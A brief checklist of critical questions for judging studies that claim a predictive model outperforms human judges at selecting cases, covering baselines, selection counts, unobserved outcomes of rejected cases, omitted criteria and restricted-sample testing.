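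- Does the model beat the average judge, the best judge or a committee?
- Did the model and the judges select the same number of cases?
- Did anyone observe how the rejected cases would have turned out? If not, does the result survive the assumption that the judges had good reasons to reject them?
- Could the judges have wanted something that the criterion leaves out?
- If a cue seems useless, did the researchers test it on all the candidates or only on those who got in?
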